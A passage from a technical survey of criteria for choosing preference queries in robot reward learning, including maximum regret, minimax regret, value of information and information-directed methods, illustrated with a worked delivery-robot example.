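3. Score every pair of vectors by
$$\text{score}(A,B) = P(w_A)\,P(w_B)\,\big[r(w_A,w_B)+r(w_B,w_A)\big].$$
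4. Show the person the two trajectories that belong to the highest-scoring pair.
5. Multiply the probability of each vector by $p$ if it agrees with the answer and by $1-p$ if it disagrees, rescale, and return to step 3.
6. After the last answer, average the vectors according to their probabilities and plan the best trajectory for this mean.

The two probabilities in the score keep the robot from asking about mistakes that would be costly but are no longer plausible. The score also has an interpretation as part of an average. Suppose the robot drew a hypothesis at random from the posterior and planned for it, while the true weights were a second, independent draw. The expected regret would be

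$$\sum_{A}\sum_{B} P(w_A)\,P(w_B)\,r(w_A,w_B),$$

and each pair of hypotheses would contribute exactly its score to this sum. The maximum-regret criterion selects the pair with the largest contribution.

Step 6 selects the final trajectory to minimise the average regret over all hypotheses, whereas the queries are chosen to target the single worst plausible mistake. Since the reward is linear, the average reward of a trajectory over the posterior equals its reward under the mean weights: $\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\phi]=\mathbb{E}[w]\cdot\phi$. Planning for the mean weights therefore maximises expected reward, which is the same as minimising expected regret in the difference form.

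### An example with three trajectories

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route F, a safe route S or a middle route M. Each route is scored from 0 to 1 on speed and on clearance from people, which gives F (1, 0), M (0.8, 0.7) and S (0, 1). The robot considers four hypotheses equally likely and assumes that the person answers correctly with probability $p = 0.85$.

| Hypothesis | Weights (speed, clearance) | Reward of F | Reward of M | Reward of S | Best route |
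|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.900 | 0.790 | 0.100 | F |
| $w_2$ | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.300 | M |
| $w_3$ | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.550 | 0.755 | 0.450 | M |
| $w_4$ | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.100 | 0.710 | 0.900 | S |

If the robot takes S and $w_1$ is true, the person loses 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The person loses the same amount from the opposite mistake, so the symmetric regret of $w_1$ and $w_4$ is 1.6. The next table shows this value for every pair, along with the scores at three stages of the questioning.

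| Pair | Routes shown | Symmetric regret | Score at the start | Score after F beats S | Score after M then beats F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1, w_4$ | F and S | 1.600 | **0.100** | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| $w_2, w_4$ | M and S | 0.660 | 0.041 | 0.012 | **0.021** |
| $w_3, w_4$ | M and S | 0.495 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| $w_1, w_3$ | F and M | 0.315 | 0.020 | **0.031** | 0.010 |
| $w_1, w_2$ | F and M | 0.180 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
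| $w_2, w_3$ | M and M | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At the start, every pair has the same product of probabilities, 1/16, so the robot asks about the pair with the largest symmetric regret, F and S. This pair's score is about half the sum of all the scores.

Suppose the person prefers F. This answer fits the first three hypotheses but not $w_4$, so the robot multiplies the probability of each of the first three by 0.85 and that of $w_4$ by 0.15. After rescaling, the first three have a probability of 0.315 each and $w_4$ has 0.056. Confusing $w_1$ with $w_4$ would still cause the largest regret, but $w_4$ is now unlikely, so the score of that pair falls from 0.100 to 0.028. The score of the pair $w_1$ and $w_3$ rises to 0.031, so the robot asks about F and M next.

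The margin is narrow. The robot would repeat the first question if it assumed that the person was right less than about 84% of the time, or if the person had chosen S at $p = 0.85$. The second query stays the same if ratios of rewards replace the differences. It then scores 0.039, compared with 0.031 for repeating the first.

Suppose the person now prefers M to F. F earns more than M only under $w_1$, so the posterior becomes 0.075, 0.425, 0.425 and 0.075. The mean weights are (0.606, 0.394), under which F earns 0.61, M earns 0.76 and S earns 0.39. If the questions end here, the robot takes M; otherwise, the next question compares M with S. If the person had preferred F to M, $w_1$ would have a probability of 0.72 and the robot would take F.

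The robot never separates $w_2$ from $w_3$. Their symmetric regret is zero because M is the best route under both. They also rank the three routes in the same order, so under the fixed-$p$ model every answer multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Other criteria might choose a question that separates them. Suppose the robot could also show two poor routes with the features (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.9). The first is better under $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the second is better under $w_3$ and $w_4$. With the posterior above, the robot would consider both answers equally likely, so the question would have an information gain of 0.39 bits, the maximum for any question at $p = 0.85$. Comparing M with S would gain only 0.12 bits. Yet the robot would still take M after either answer about the two poor routes.

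The saving has the same drawback as in the coffee table example with a single gap. If the best routes under $w_2$ and $w_3$ differ in another building, the robot has no evidence to decide between $w_2$ and $w_3$.

### Computing cost

For the simulated car, Wilde and colleagues drew 200 weight vectors, which give 40,000 ordered pairs. The score does not depend on the order of the two vectors, and a vector paired with itself scores zero, so only 19,900 pairs need checking. A program can compute the symmetric regrets once, before the first question, because neither the vectors nor their trajectories change. After each answer, it only has to multiply the stored regrets by the new probabilities and find the largest product.

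Information gain takes more arithmetic per pair because computing it requires predicting the person's answer. With 200 hypotheses and the same 19,900 pairs, the program adds up about 4 million terms for each possible answer every time it selects a query. The maximum-regret score has no sum over possible answers, and the response model affects it only through the posterior.

Planning can easily take more computation than this saves. Maximum regret needs a best trajectory for every hypothesis, whereas information gain can score any trajectories, including random ones. In the driving simulations, the information-gain program chose among 500,000 pairs of random trajectories, which it generated without a planner. The planning for maximum regret can be done before the person arrives, but a new scenario requires new trajectories. For the mobile robot, Wilde and colleagues planned separately for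 each of three combinations of start and goal. Many weight vectors shared a best path, so the samples produced only 5 to 32 different paths, which allow 10 to 496 different questions.

A fixed sample also limits how precisely the robot can learn. Eight correct answers could be enough to single out one of 200 hypotheses, and further questions could not refine the estimate because the algorithm never draws new vectors near the plausible ones. This is harmless if the best trajectory for some sampled hypothesis suits the person well, but with many features, 200 random vectors may not include such a hypothesis.

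### Correcting a poor planner

A rule that searches for large regrets is especially vulnerable to a planner that sometimes returns a bad trajectory. In the delivery example, suppose the planner returned S for $w_2$ when it should have returned M. The symmetric regret of $w_1$ and $w_2$ would then appear to be 0.40 instead of 0.18, and the robot would overrate how much it matters to tell them apart. The regret of $w_2$ and $w_3$ would come out as −0.165 instead of zero, and that of $w_2$ and $w_4$ would drop to zero because the planner would return S for both.

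Wilde and colleagues sampled trajectories for the simulated car beforehand and used them as a lookup table, which corrects such errors if it contains a better trajectory. If M is in the table, the program finds that M earns 0.77 under $w_2$ while S earns 0.30, and replaces S with M. Each check needs only a dot product, so searching the table takes little computation compared with planning.

The shared table that Botros and colleagues use to prevent negative regrets also supports their regret bounds. They prove that the lowest cost in the table, as a function of the weights, keeps the shape that these bounds rely on. The table contains only trajectories that have already been found, so their guarantee depends on the quality of the planner. If the planner's cost is always within a factor $\alpha$ of the lowest possible cost, and the table's relative regret is at most $\beta$, then for any weights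 the table contains a trajectory that costs at most $\alpha(1+\beta)$ times the minimum. For example, if the planner's cost is up to 10% above the minimum and the relative regret is at most 5%, the limit is 15.5% above the minimum.

The *APReL* library includes maximum regret as a benchmark, for pairwise comparisons only. According to its documentation paper, the criterion aims to find the best behaviour instead of the reward function, which is a slightly different goal from the rest of the library. The library's version first chooses two weight vectors and then calls a planner for their trajectories. A 2019 rule by Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, which looks for two vectors that are both likely and disagree with each other, works in the same order. For that rule, *APReL* replaces the planner with a choice from a predefined set of trajectories, although users can add their own planner. If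 the regret rule uses such a set, it picks trajectories from the set without running an optimiser. The regrets are consistent with one another, but they measure losses against the best trajectory in the set, which may be worse than the best one possible.

### Choosing better hypotheses to compare

The quality of the questions thus depends on the weight vectors the robot starts from. Uniform sampling wastes many of these vectors. If the weights in the delivery example are non-negative and sum to 1, M is the best route whenever the weight on speed lies between 0.27 and 0.78. About half of a uniform sample would fall in this range, and in about 38% of all pairs both vectors would have the same best route. A more serious risk is that the sample misses a small region of weights whose best trajectory differs greatly from the others.

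In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) choose weight vectors one at a time, each time picking the weights for which the trajectories found so far might serve a person worst. The algorithm starts by planning a trajectory for each vector that puts all the weight on a single feature. These vectors are the corners of the first region. The algorithm then finds the weights inside the region with the largest possible regret, plans a trajectory for them, and splits the region at that point. It continues with whichever region has the largest remaining regret.

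Computing the regret exactly would require a planner call for every weight vector under consideration, so the algorithm uses an upper bound instead. The best attainable reward is a convex function of the weights, so inside a region it can't rise above the flat surface through its known values at the corners. The gap between this surface and the reward of the best trajectory found so far is the upper bound on the regret, and a linear programme finds where the gap is widest. The planner runs only once for each weight vector that the algorithm adds.

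In the delivery example, the first two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which the planner returns F and S, each with a reward of 1. For vectors between these two, the best reward can't exceed 1. The bound on regret is largest at (0.5, 0.5), where F and S both earn only 0.5, so the regret could be as high as 0.5. The planner finds M there, with a reward of 0.75, so the actual regret is 0.25. These three planner calls have found all three routes. Two more calls, at about (0.78, 0.22) and (0.27, 0.73), reduce the bound to zero and show that no other route could be better for anyone.

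Harder problems need more calls, but the method still outperforms uniform sampling. In the 2023 simulations of a vehicle with a limited turning radius and three objectives, the method had a median largest regret of 0.17 after adding three vectors to the initial ones, while uniform sampling still had 0.23 after adding ten. With four objectives and 20 added vectors, Botros and colleagues later reported average largest regrets of 0.05 for their method and 0.34 for uniform sampling. Selecting 14 vectors for the four-objective problem took about half a second on a laptop.

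Both papers also tested whether the better set helps a robot learn from comparisons. The simulated user had four objectives and answered ten questions without errors. For each question, the robot paired the trajectory the user had preferred last time with another, which it chose either at random or by regret. Under both rules, the trajectories from the new method led to a lower final error than those from uniform sampling. The uniform sets sometimes contained no trajectory close to the user's optimum, so learning stalled no matter how many questions the robot asked. Larger sets did not solve this, and they slowed learning slightly.

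The test favours the new method somewhat, because some of the simulated users had weights taken directly from the vectors the method had selected. But other users had weights from the uniform sample, and the new method's trajectories were nearly optimal for them too. The simulated users also answered without error, which makes the task easier than it would be with people.

The method can stall when the planner is unreliable. On a routing problem for 20 vehicles with only an approximate solver, the original algorithm stopped making progress after three steps because poor solutions made the bound look like zero. In the 2024 version, Botros and colleagues added the lookup table and made the algorithm continue with the largest region whenever this happens. Even so, they conclude that uniform sampling can be more robust when the solver is very poor.

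A selected set also changes what the starting probabilities mean. If the robot has no reason to favour any weights, vectors from a uniform sample can all start with the same probability. The new method places vectors where the trajectories change, so equal probabilities would favour people whose weights are near those changes. To represent a uniform prior, each vector would need a probability proportional to the size of the part of weight space it stands for. Botros and colleagues offer a version for when a prior is available, which multiplies each region's regret bound by the probability that the person's weights lie in that region. Like the maximum-regret score, this version avoids large regrets that are unlikely to matter.

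### Slider answers

The criterion needs little change if the person can also indicate how much better one trajectory is. In the 2021 study by Wilde and colleagues, the person moves a slider between −1, a strong preference for trajectory B, and 1, a strong preference for trajectory A. Without noise, the assumed position is

$$\psi = \frac{w\cdot(\phi_A-\phi_B)}{\alpha\,\delta(w)},$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Here $\delta(w)$ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories under the person's weights. The saturation parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how large a share of that difference the person needs to see before moving the slider all the way. The full model adds Gaussian noise and rounds the position to the nearest step.

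The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so each hypothesis now consists of a weight vector and a value of $\alpha$. The score is still the product of two posterior probabilities and the symmetric regret. The regret depends only on the weights, so $\alpha$ affects the choice of query only through the probabilities. With steps of 0.1, the slider has 21 positions, and information gain has to sum over all of them. The maximum-regret score takes the same amount of computation as before.

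A slider changes how much the robot learns from an answer. A noise-free choice between two trajectories leaves the half of the weight space where the chosen trajectory has at least as much reward as the other. If the slider is between the two ends, only the weights that predict exactly that position remain. If it is at an end, the remaining weights are those that make the preferred trajectory better by at least a certain margin. In both cases, the remaining weights are a subset of those that a choice would have left. Wilde and colleagues conclude that for the same noise-free queries, the worst-case error with a slider is never larger than with a choice.

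In the delivery example, a slider could separate the two hypotheses $w_2$ and $w_3$, which choices never separate. When the robot compares F with S and $\alpha$ is 1, a person with the weights $w_2$ moves the slider to 0.85 and a person with the weights $w_3$ moves it to 0.33. The difference of 0.52 is about five times the noise level of 0.1 in the main simulations, but only one and a half times the level of 0.35 that Wilde and colleagues assumed for real users. Uncertainty about $\alpha$ makes the hypotheses even harder to tell apart, since a person with the weights $w_3$ and an $\alpha$ of 0.39 would also move the slider to about 0.85.

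## Criteria that estimate the regret left after the answer

The maximum-regret criterion ranks questions by how much regret would result now from confusing two hypotheses, and does not estimate how much the answer would reduce that regret. Wilde and colleagues call the rule greedy, but a greedy method in the usual sense would compute the error left after each possible question and choose the question that leaves the least.

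Symmetric regret also counts losses that the robot would not risk. In the delivery example from the previous section, $w_1$ and $w_4$ have a symmetric regret of 1.6. But a robot that considers all four hypotheses equally likely would take the middle route M instead of F or S, and its regret would be at most 0.19 under any of them.

### Expected regret and worst-case regret

Let $\xi_w$ be the best trajectory for the weights $w$, and let $b$ be the robot's probabilities over the hypotheses. If the robot takes the trajectory with the smallest average loss, its expected regret is

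$$\mathrm{ER}(b) = \min_{\xi}\sum_{w} b(w)\,\big[R_w(\xi_w)-R_w(\xi)\big].$$

Worst-case regret ignores the probabilities and uses only the set $\mathcal{F}$ of hypotheses that are still possible:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{F}) = \min_{\xi}\max_{w\in\mathcal{F}}\,\big[R_w(\xi_w)-R_w(\xi)\big].$$

To score a question $Q$, the robot updates its beliefs for each answer $q$ that the person might give, chooses the best trajectory for each updated belief, and combines the results:

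$$\mathrm{ER}^{+}(Q)=\sum_q P(q\mid Q)\,\mathrm{ER}(b_q), \qquad \mathrm{MMR}^{+}(Q)=\max_q \mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{F}_q).$$

The worst-case version needs answers without errors, because otherwise $\mathcal{F}$ never shrinks.

In the delivery example, the three routes compare as follows before any question.

| Route | Loss under $w_1$ | Loss under $w_2$ | Loss under $w_3$ | Loss under $w_4$ | Expected regret | Worst-case regret |
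|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.07 | 0.205 | 0.80 | 0.269 | 0.80 |
| M | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | **0.075** | **0.19** |
| S | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.305 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.80 |

The next table shows how much regret would remain after the person answers each question, if they never err. Its last row is the previous section's pair of poor routes, which the maximum-regret criterion never selects.

| Question | Hypotheses behind each answer | Largest symmetric regret | Information gain (bits) | Expected regret left | Worst-case regret left |
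|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F or S | $w_1,w_2,w_3$ / $w_4$ | **1.600** | 0.81 | **0.0275** | **0.11** |
| M or S | $w_1,w_2,w_3$ / $w_4$ | 0.660 | 0.81 | **0.0275** | **0.11** |
| F or M | $w_1$ / $w_2,w_3,w_4$ | 0.315 | 0.81 | 0.0475 | 0.19 |
| Two poor routes | $w_1,w_2$ / $w_3,w_4$ | – | **1.00** | 0.0650 | 0.19 |

If the person prefers F to S, for example, the first three hypotheses remain. The robot still takes M, which loses 0.11 under $w_1$ and nothing under the other two. If the person prefers S, only $w_4$ remains and the robot takes S with no loss. The expected regret is therefore 0.11/4 = 0.0275. Information gain ranks the comparison of the poor routes first because its answer halves the set of hypotheses, but that answer leaves more than twice as much expected regret as the comparison of F and S.

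Maximum-regret selection chooses the question between F and S, which ties for the best question by both measures. The tie assumes that the person never errs. With logistic answers and rewards multiplied by ten, asking about M and S leaves an expected regret of 0.038, while asking about F and S leaves 0.050. A person with the weights $w_3$ only slightly prefers F to S, with rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 before scaling, and would name the wrong one 27% of the time. The same person would err only 5% of the time between M and S. Symmetric regret is large when the two hypotheses behind a question clearly disagree, but it doesn't depend on how people with other weights would answer.

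### Comparing the safest choice with its rival

Worst-case regret was used to learn preferences long before robots asked about trajectories. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) studied software that makes a decision for a user whose preferences it only partly knows. The software chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, called the minimax-regret option. In the delivery example this is M, which guarantees that no other route would have given the person more than 0.19 extra reward.

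Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to sequences of decisions. The unknown there is a vector $r$ with one reward for every action in every state. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, has a vector $f$ of discounted frequencies with which it visits those states and actions. Its value is $r\cdot f$, the same form as the weighted sum $w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$ for a trajectory. The minimax-regret policy solves

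$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\max_{g}\;\big(r\cdot g - r\cdot f\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains the rewards that fit the answers so far. This is a game in which an adversary picks the reward $r$, and a rival policy $g$, that make the robot's choice look as bad as possible.

The robot can also use the solution to choose its next question. In the current-solution strategy, it asks only about things that affect its own best choice or the adversary's rival. If the questions are comparisons, it can show the person both. In the delivery example, the safest route is M, and its worst case is a person with the weights $w_4$, who should have had S, so the robot asks about M and S instead of F and S. A preference for M excludes $w_4$ and lowers the worst-case regret to 0.11. A preference for the rival does not always lower the worst-case regret, because it does not rule out the weights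 the adversary chose. In this example, it excludes all the other weights, so the regret falls to zero.

Regan and Boutilier tested the strategy with questions of the form "is this reward at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint between the reward's current limits. The strategy selects the reward with the widest range after weighting each range by how often the robot's policy or the rival collects that reward. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its original value. A rule that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem, allocating computing resources between servers, the strategy queried only 12% of the 900 rewards and reduced regret almost to zero in 200 questions.

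These results support the main premise of maximum regret, that a robot can find the best behaviour without learning most of the reward function. However, they come from simulated users who answered questions about single rewards and never made mistakes. Finding the adversary's best reply exactly also requires a mixed-integer programme with one yes-or-no variable per state and action, which is practical only for small problems. A simpler linear approximation had an average error well under 10%.

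*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) adapts the same strategy to a probability distribution over weights, so that it works without excluding any hypothesis. The pairwise expected regret of choosing $x$ instead of $y$ counts only the cases in which $y$ is better:

$$\mathrm{PER}(x,y)=\sum_w b(w)\,\max\{0,\;R_w(y)-R_w(x)\}.$$

For each option, the program finds the challenger with the largest pairwise expected regret. It recommends the option for which this regret is smallest and, if it needs more information, asks the person to compare that option with its challenger. In the delivery example, the largest regrets are 0.0475 for M, 0.221 for F and 0.366 for S, so the robot would recommend M and ask the person to compare it with S, as the worst-case strategy does.

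### Looking one answer ahead

The current-solution strategy takes the robot's present plan into account but still does not compute what an answer would achieve. Wang and Boutilier's software did. It asked whether the user preferred a certain outcome to a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and it scored each possible question by the minimax regret after "yes" and after "no". They tried several ways to combine the two numbers. The most cautious one maximises the guaranteed improvement,

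$$\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{F})-\max\{\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{yes}}),\,\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{no}})\},$$

and it failed badly. In simulated auctions for three goods, it stalled within five questions in every run, with an average worst-case regret of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each remaining question had at least one answer that would not help, so its guaranteed improvement was zero. The question about F and M in the delivery example has this flaw. An answer of "F" would remove all regret, but an answer of "M" would leave the worst case at 0.19.

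Weighting the two results by the probability of each answer, which gives the expected improvement, solved the problem. Average worst-case regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the true loss was below 10% after five. Wang and Boutilier proved that some question always has a positive expected improvement as long as any worst-case regret remains. They used probabilities only to choose questions and still made the final decision by minimax regret, so inaccurate probabilities could require extra questions without invalidating the guarantee.

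If the robot uses probabilities for the final decision too, it can minimise the expected regret left after the answer, $\mathrm{ER}^{+}(Q)$. This is equivalent to maximising the expected value of information, a much older quantity. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it as the expected reward of the best recommendation after the answer, minus the expected reward of the best recommendation now. The two criteria agree because regret is the reward of the ideal trajectory minus the reward of the chosen one, and the expected reward of the ideal trajectory does not depend on the question.

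Trying every pair and every answer is expensive, but there is a shortcut. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed under very general assumptions that the best set of options to ask about is also the best set to recommend, if the user could pick a favourite from it. With error-free answers, the robot can therefore look for the pair that maximises

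$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max\{R_w(\xi_A),R_w(\xi_B)\}\big],$$

which involves no updating at all. In the delivery example, a menu of M and S is worth 0.80 on average, F and M 0.78, and F and S 0.76. The maximum-regret pair is the worst menu of the three. It still makes an equally good question, because the robot is free to take M after the person answers "F".

Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson (2021), in *Efficient exact computation of setwise minimax regret for interactive preference elicitation*, use the worst-case counterpart, choosing the set of options that minimizes a user's largest possible loss, given that the user picks the best option in the set. This loss is 0.11 for M and S, compared with 0.19 for F and M and 0.205 for F and S.

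A criterion that looks only one answer ahead can fail when people make mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot assumes the person is right 85% of the time. If it asks about F and S and hears "S", the probability of $w_4$ rises from 0.25 to 0.65, but M still has the highest average reward. M also stays best after every other answer to the questions in the table above, so every question leaves the expected regret at 0.075 and appears worthless. Two answers of "S" in a row would change the plan, but the criterion assigns no value to the first because it doesn't consider the second. By this criterion, the questions have value only when the assumed reliability exceeds about 88%. Maximum regret avoids this problem because its score doesn't depend on whether the next answer alone would change the plan.

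Replanning for each possible answer also takes time, even if the robot plans only for the updated mean weights. In the simulated car task of Wilde and colleagues, which has 19,900 pairs, the robot would have to call the planner 39,800 times before each question. If it instead chose among its 200 stored trajectories, it would need about 8 million reward evaluations. The maximum-regret score needs only one product per pair.

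A robot can afford the full calculation when it has few candidate questions. Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, simulated an exploration robot that can send its operator only a few images, as an underwater vehicle might. The operator labels each image as interesting or not. Let $D$ be the labels so far, $D'$ the same labels plus a new one, and $\tau_D$ the path that the robot would plan from $D$. The score of an image is

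$$\mathbb{E}_{D'\mid D}\big[R(\tau_{D'};D')-R(\tau_{D};D')\big],$$

the reward that the robot expects to gain by replanning once it has the label. For every unlabelled image, the robot adds each of the two labels in turn, plans a new path, and weights the results by the predicted probability of each label. In some simulated environments with limited bandwidth, this robot collected up to 17% more reward per mission than with the next-best criterion. The comparison included information gain, but the questions were about single images, so it does not show how the criterion would perform with pairs of trajectories.

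### Information about a difference in return

Lindner and colleagues avoid replanning after every hypothetical answer. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning, first finds two plausible policies whose relative value is very uncertain, then looks for the question that reveals the most about that relative value. They rejected a more direct objective, the information gained about which policy is best, because a probability distribution over all policies is too large to compute and because the objective would treat the choice between two almost equally good policies as important.

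Let $\hat G(\pi)$ be the robot's belief about the return of a policy $\pi$, meaning the total discounted reward it would earn. From a set $\Pi_c$ of candidate policies, the robot selects the two for which the difference in return has the highest entropy:

$$\pi_1,\pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c} H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\big).$$

It then chooses the question whose answer $y$ is expected to carry the most information about this difference:

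$$q^{*}=\arg\max_{q}\; I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,(q,y)\big).$$

The first step closely resembles maximum regret. If the robot's belief is Gaussian, the highest entropy means the largest variance. For a reward that is linear in features, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[w\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_2)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\Big[\big((w-w')\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_2)\big)^2\Big],$$

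where $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the posterior. The product inside the square has the same form as symmetric regret. Maximum regret evaluates it for the two hypotheses that produced the trajectories, while the variance averages its square over all pairs of hypotheses. In the delivery example, the variance is 0.35 for F and S, 0.10 for M and S, and 0.07 for F and M, so both methods single out F and S.

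Maximum regret has no equivalent of the second step, since it always shows the person the two trajectories themselves. Lindner and colleagues' method can pick any question that bears on the difference, such as a rating of a single state or a comparison of two short clips. For example, the robot that gathers food can ask about the apple and the corn without showing either of its plans.

Lindner and colleagues calculate both steps exactly when a Gaussian process represents the reward and each answer is a noisy measurement of a weighted sum of rewards. They treat comparisons of trajectories as such measurements. The best question is then the one that leaves the smallest variance in the difference. This variance is the same whatever the person answers, so the program doesn't have to consider each possible answer. For larger problems, they use a neural network instead of the Gaussian process and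 approximate the calculation.

Most of the computation goes into producing the candidate policies. The robot draws a reward function from its posterior, solves a full reinforcement-learning problem to find a nearly optimal policy for it, and repeats this until it has a set. Lindner and colleagues save time by updating the set only at intervals and by training from earlier policies instead of from scratch. Maximum-regret selection also needs a planner, but can do all the planning beforehand.

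Variance is also an imperfect substitute for regret. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that one policy is better than another, by an amount between 2 and 10. Questions that narrow this range reduce the variance considerably but hardly affect which policy the robot should choose. Expected regret would be small, since it counts only the 1% chance that the robot chooses the wrong policy.

### A criterion for any measure of similarity

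A robot may need its learned reward for more than finding one good trajectory. Ellis and colleagues therefore leave it to the designer to say what makes two reward functions similar. The designer supplies a function $f(w,w')$ that is high when the two hypotheses are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The robot does not know the true weights, so it uses a second draw from the posterior in their place and asks the question that maximises

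$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\sim b_q}\big[f(w,w')\big]\Big],$$

the average similarity of two hypotheses drawn after the answer. Once all the remaining hypotheses are equivalent, further questions have no value, even if the weights are still uncertain.

Computed literally, this would require a new sample from the posterior for every question and every answer. Applying Bayes' rule to both draws removes the need and gives

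$$\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(q\mid Q,w'')\big]},$$

in which all the averages use the present posterior. One sample is therefore enough for all candidate questions. The program still has to go through pairs of hypotheses, though. With 200 hypotheses and 19,900 candidate questions, it would add up about 400 million terms for each possible answer, a hundred times as many as information gain.

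Setting $f$ to the negative of the symmetric regret would turn this into a version of maximum regret that looks one answer ahead. In the delivery example with error-free answers, the average symmetric regret between two draws starts at 0.41. Asking about F and S, or about M and S, would lower it to 0.08. Asking about the two poor routes would lower it to 0.17, and asking about F and M would lower it to 0.19. Unlike expected regret, this average can fall even when no answer changes the plan, so a criterion based on it is less likely to stall. However, the criterion would again require a planned trajectory for every hypothesis, which Ellis and colleagues set out to avoid.

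They tested three other measures of similarity instead. The first is whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second is EPIC, a distance that treats certain reward functions with the same optimal policy as identical. The third turns the rewards of a fixed list of trajectories into choice probabilities and compares those. The comparisons and trajectories can come from the setting where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a different one. Information gain is also a special case of the formula, where $f$ is the logarithm of a hypothesis's posterior probability.

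Ellis and colleagues compared these versions with information gain in three simulations, in which about 95% of the answers agreed with the true reward:

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, most of the features had a different distribution in the setting where the reward would be used. The versions based on predicted answers and on choice probabilities both beat information gain, and each did best on its own measure.
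- In a feeding task, the robot had to learn where to hold a spoon. The questions showed one model of robot arm, and the learned reward was for another. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures.
- In a language task, the program learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. Both versions tested there beat information gain. The one based on predicted answers eventually won even on the other's measure.

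The new criteria improved on information gain by up to 85%. However, all three tasks involved a change of setting, and the new criteria used examples from the new setting while information gain did not. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of a better objective from the benefit of those examples. Ellis and colleagues also did not test maximum regret, and they measured the similarity of reward functions instead of the loss from the robot's final behaviour.

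The general criterion also has a guarantee, but only if the expected similarity is adaptively submodular, which information gain is not. Choosing one question at a time then achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement.

### A bound on regret from demonstrations

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that directly concerns regret. Instead of asking for comparisons, their robot chooses a starting state and asks an expert to demonstrate what to do from there. The expert is imperfect but more likely to pick better actions, much as in the logistic response model. The goal is a policy whose regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

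For each state and each alternative action, the robot considers how much it loses by following its current policy for one step instead of taking the alternative, if it acts optimally afterwards. Bajgar and colleagues sort this loss into three classes: zero, below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, and anything larger. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. The threshold works because a policy that loses less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step loses less than $\varepsilon$ in total. If $E$ stands for all these classes together and $\tau$ for the demonstration, the robot chooses the starting state $s_0$ that maximises

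$$I(\tau;\,E\mid s_0).$$

This criterion also measures information gain, but about whether the policy makes costly mistakes rather than about the reward. To compute it, the program samples possible values of every action, simulates the expert's demonstrations for each sample, and checks how well the demonstrations distinguish samples in which the policy makes costly mistakes from those in which it doesn't.

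The proof starts from a robot that has not yet reached its goal. There must then be a state in which the current policy has a real chance of being clearly wrong and also a real chance of being right. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so a demonstration there yields at least a certain minimum of information. The initial uncertainty $h_{\max}$ is finite, so the robot can't continue like this forever. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and an expert of reliability $\beta$, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

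$$\frac{4\,h_{\max}\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

The bound shows that learning will eventually succeed, but it is far too loose to use for planning. For 100 states, four actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, it exceeds a trillion. In a simulated grid of 100 states, a variant of the method met the same targets for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ within 50 single-action demonstrations. The proof also covers only finite sets of states and actions.

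One variant of Bajgar and colleagues' criterion weights each state's loss by how often the policy visits the state, and this weighting mattered more than the look ahead. They compared their criterion with a 2018 rule by Brown, Cui and Niekum, which asks for a demonstration wherever the current policy has a high risk of large regret. Like maximum regret, the older rule uses present regret and does not estimate how much will remain after the answer. On the grid of 100 states, which had only two possible starting points, the weighted criterion clearly beat the older rule, while the unweighted one performed about as well as the older rule. On a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, the older rule roughly matched the new criterion.

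## Simulated comparisons with information gain and other criteria

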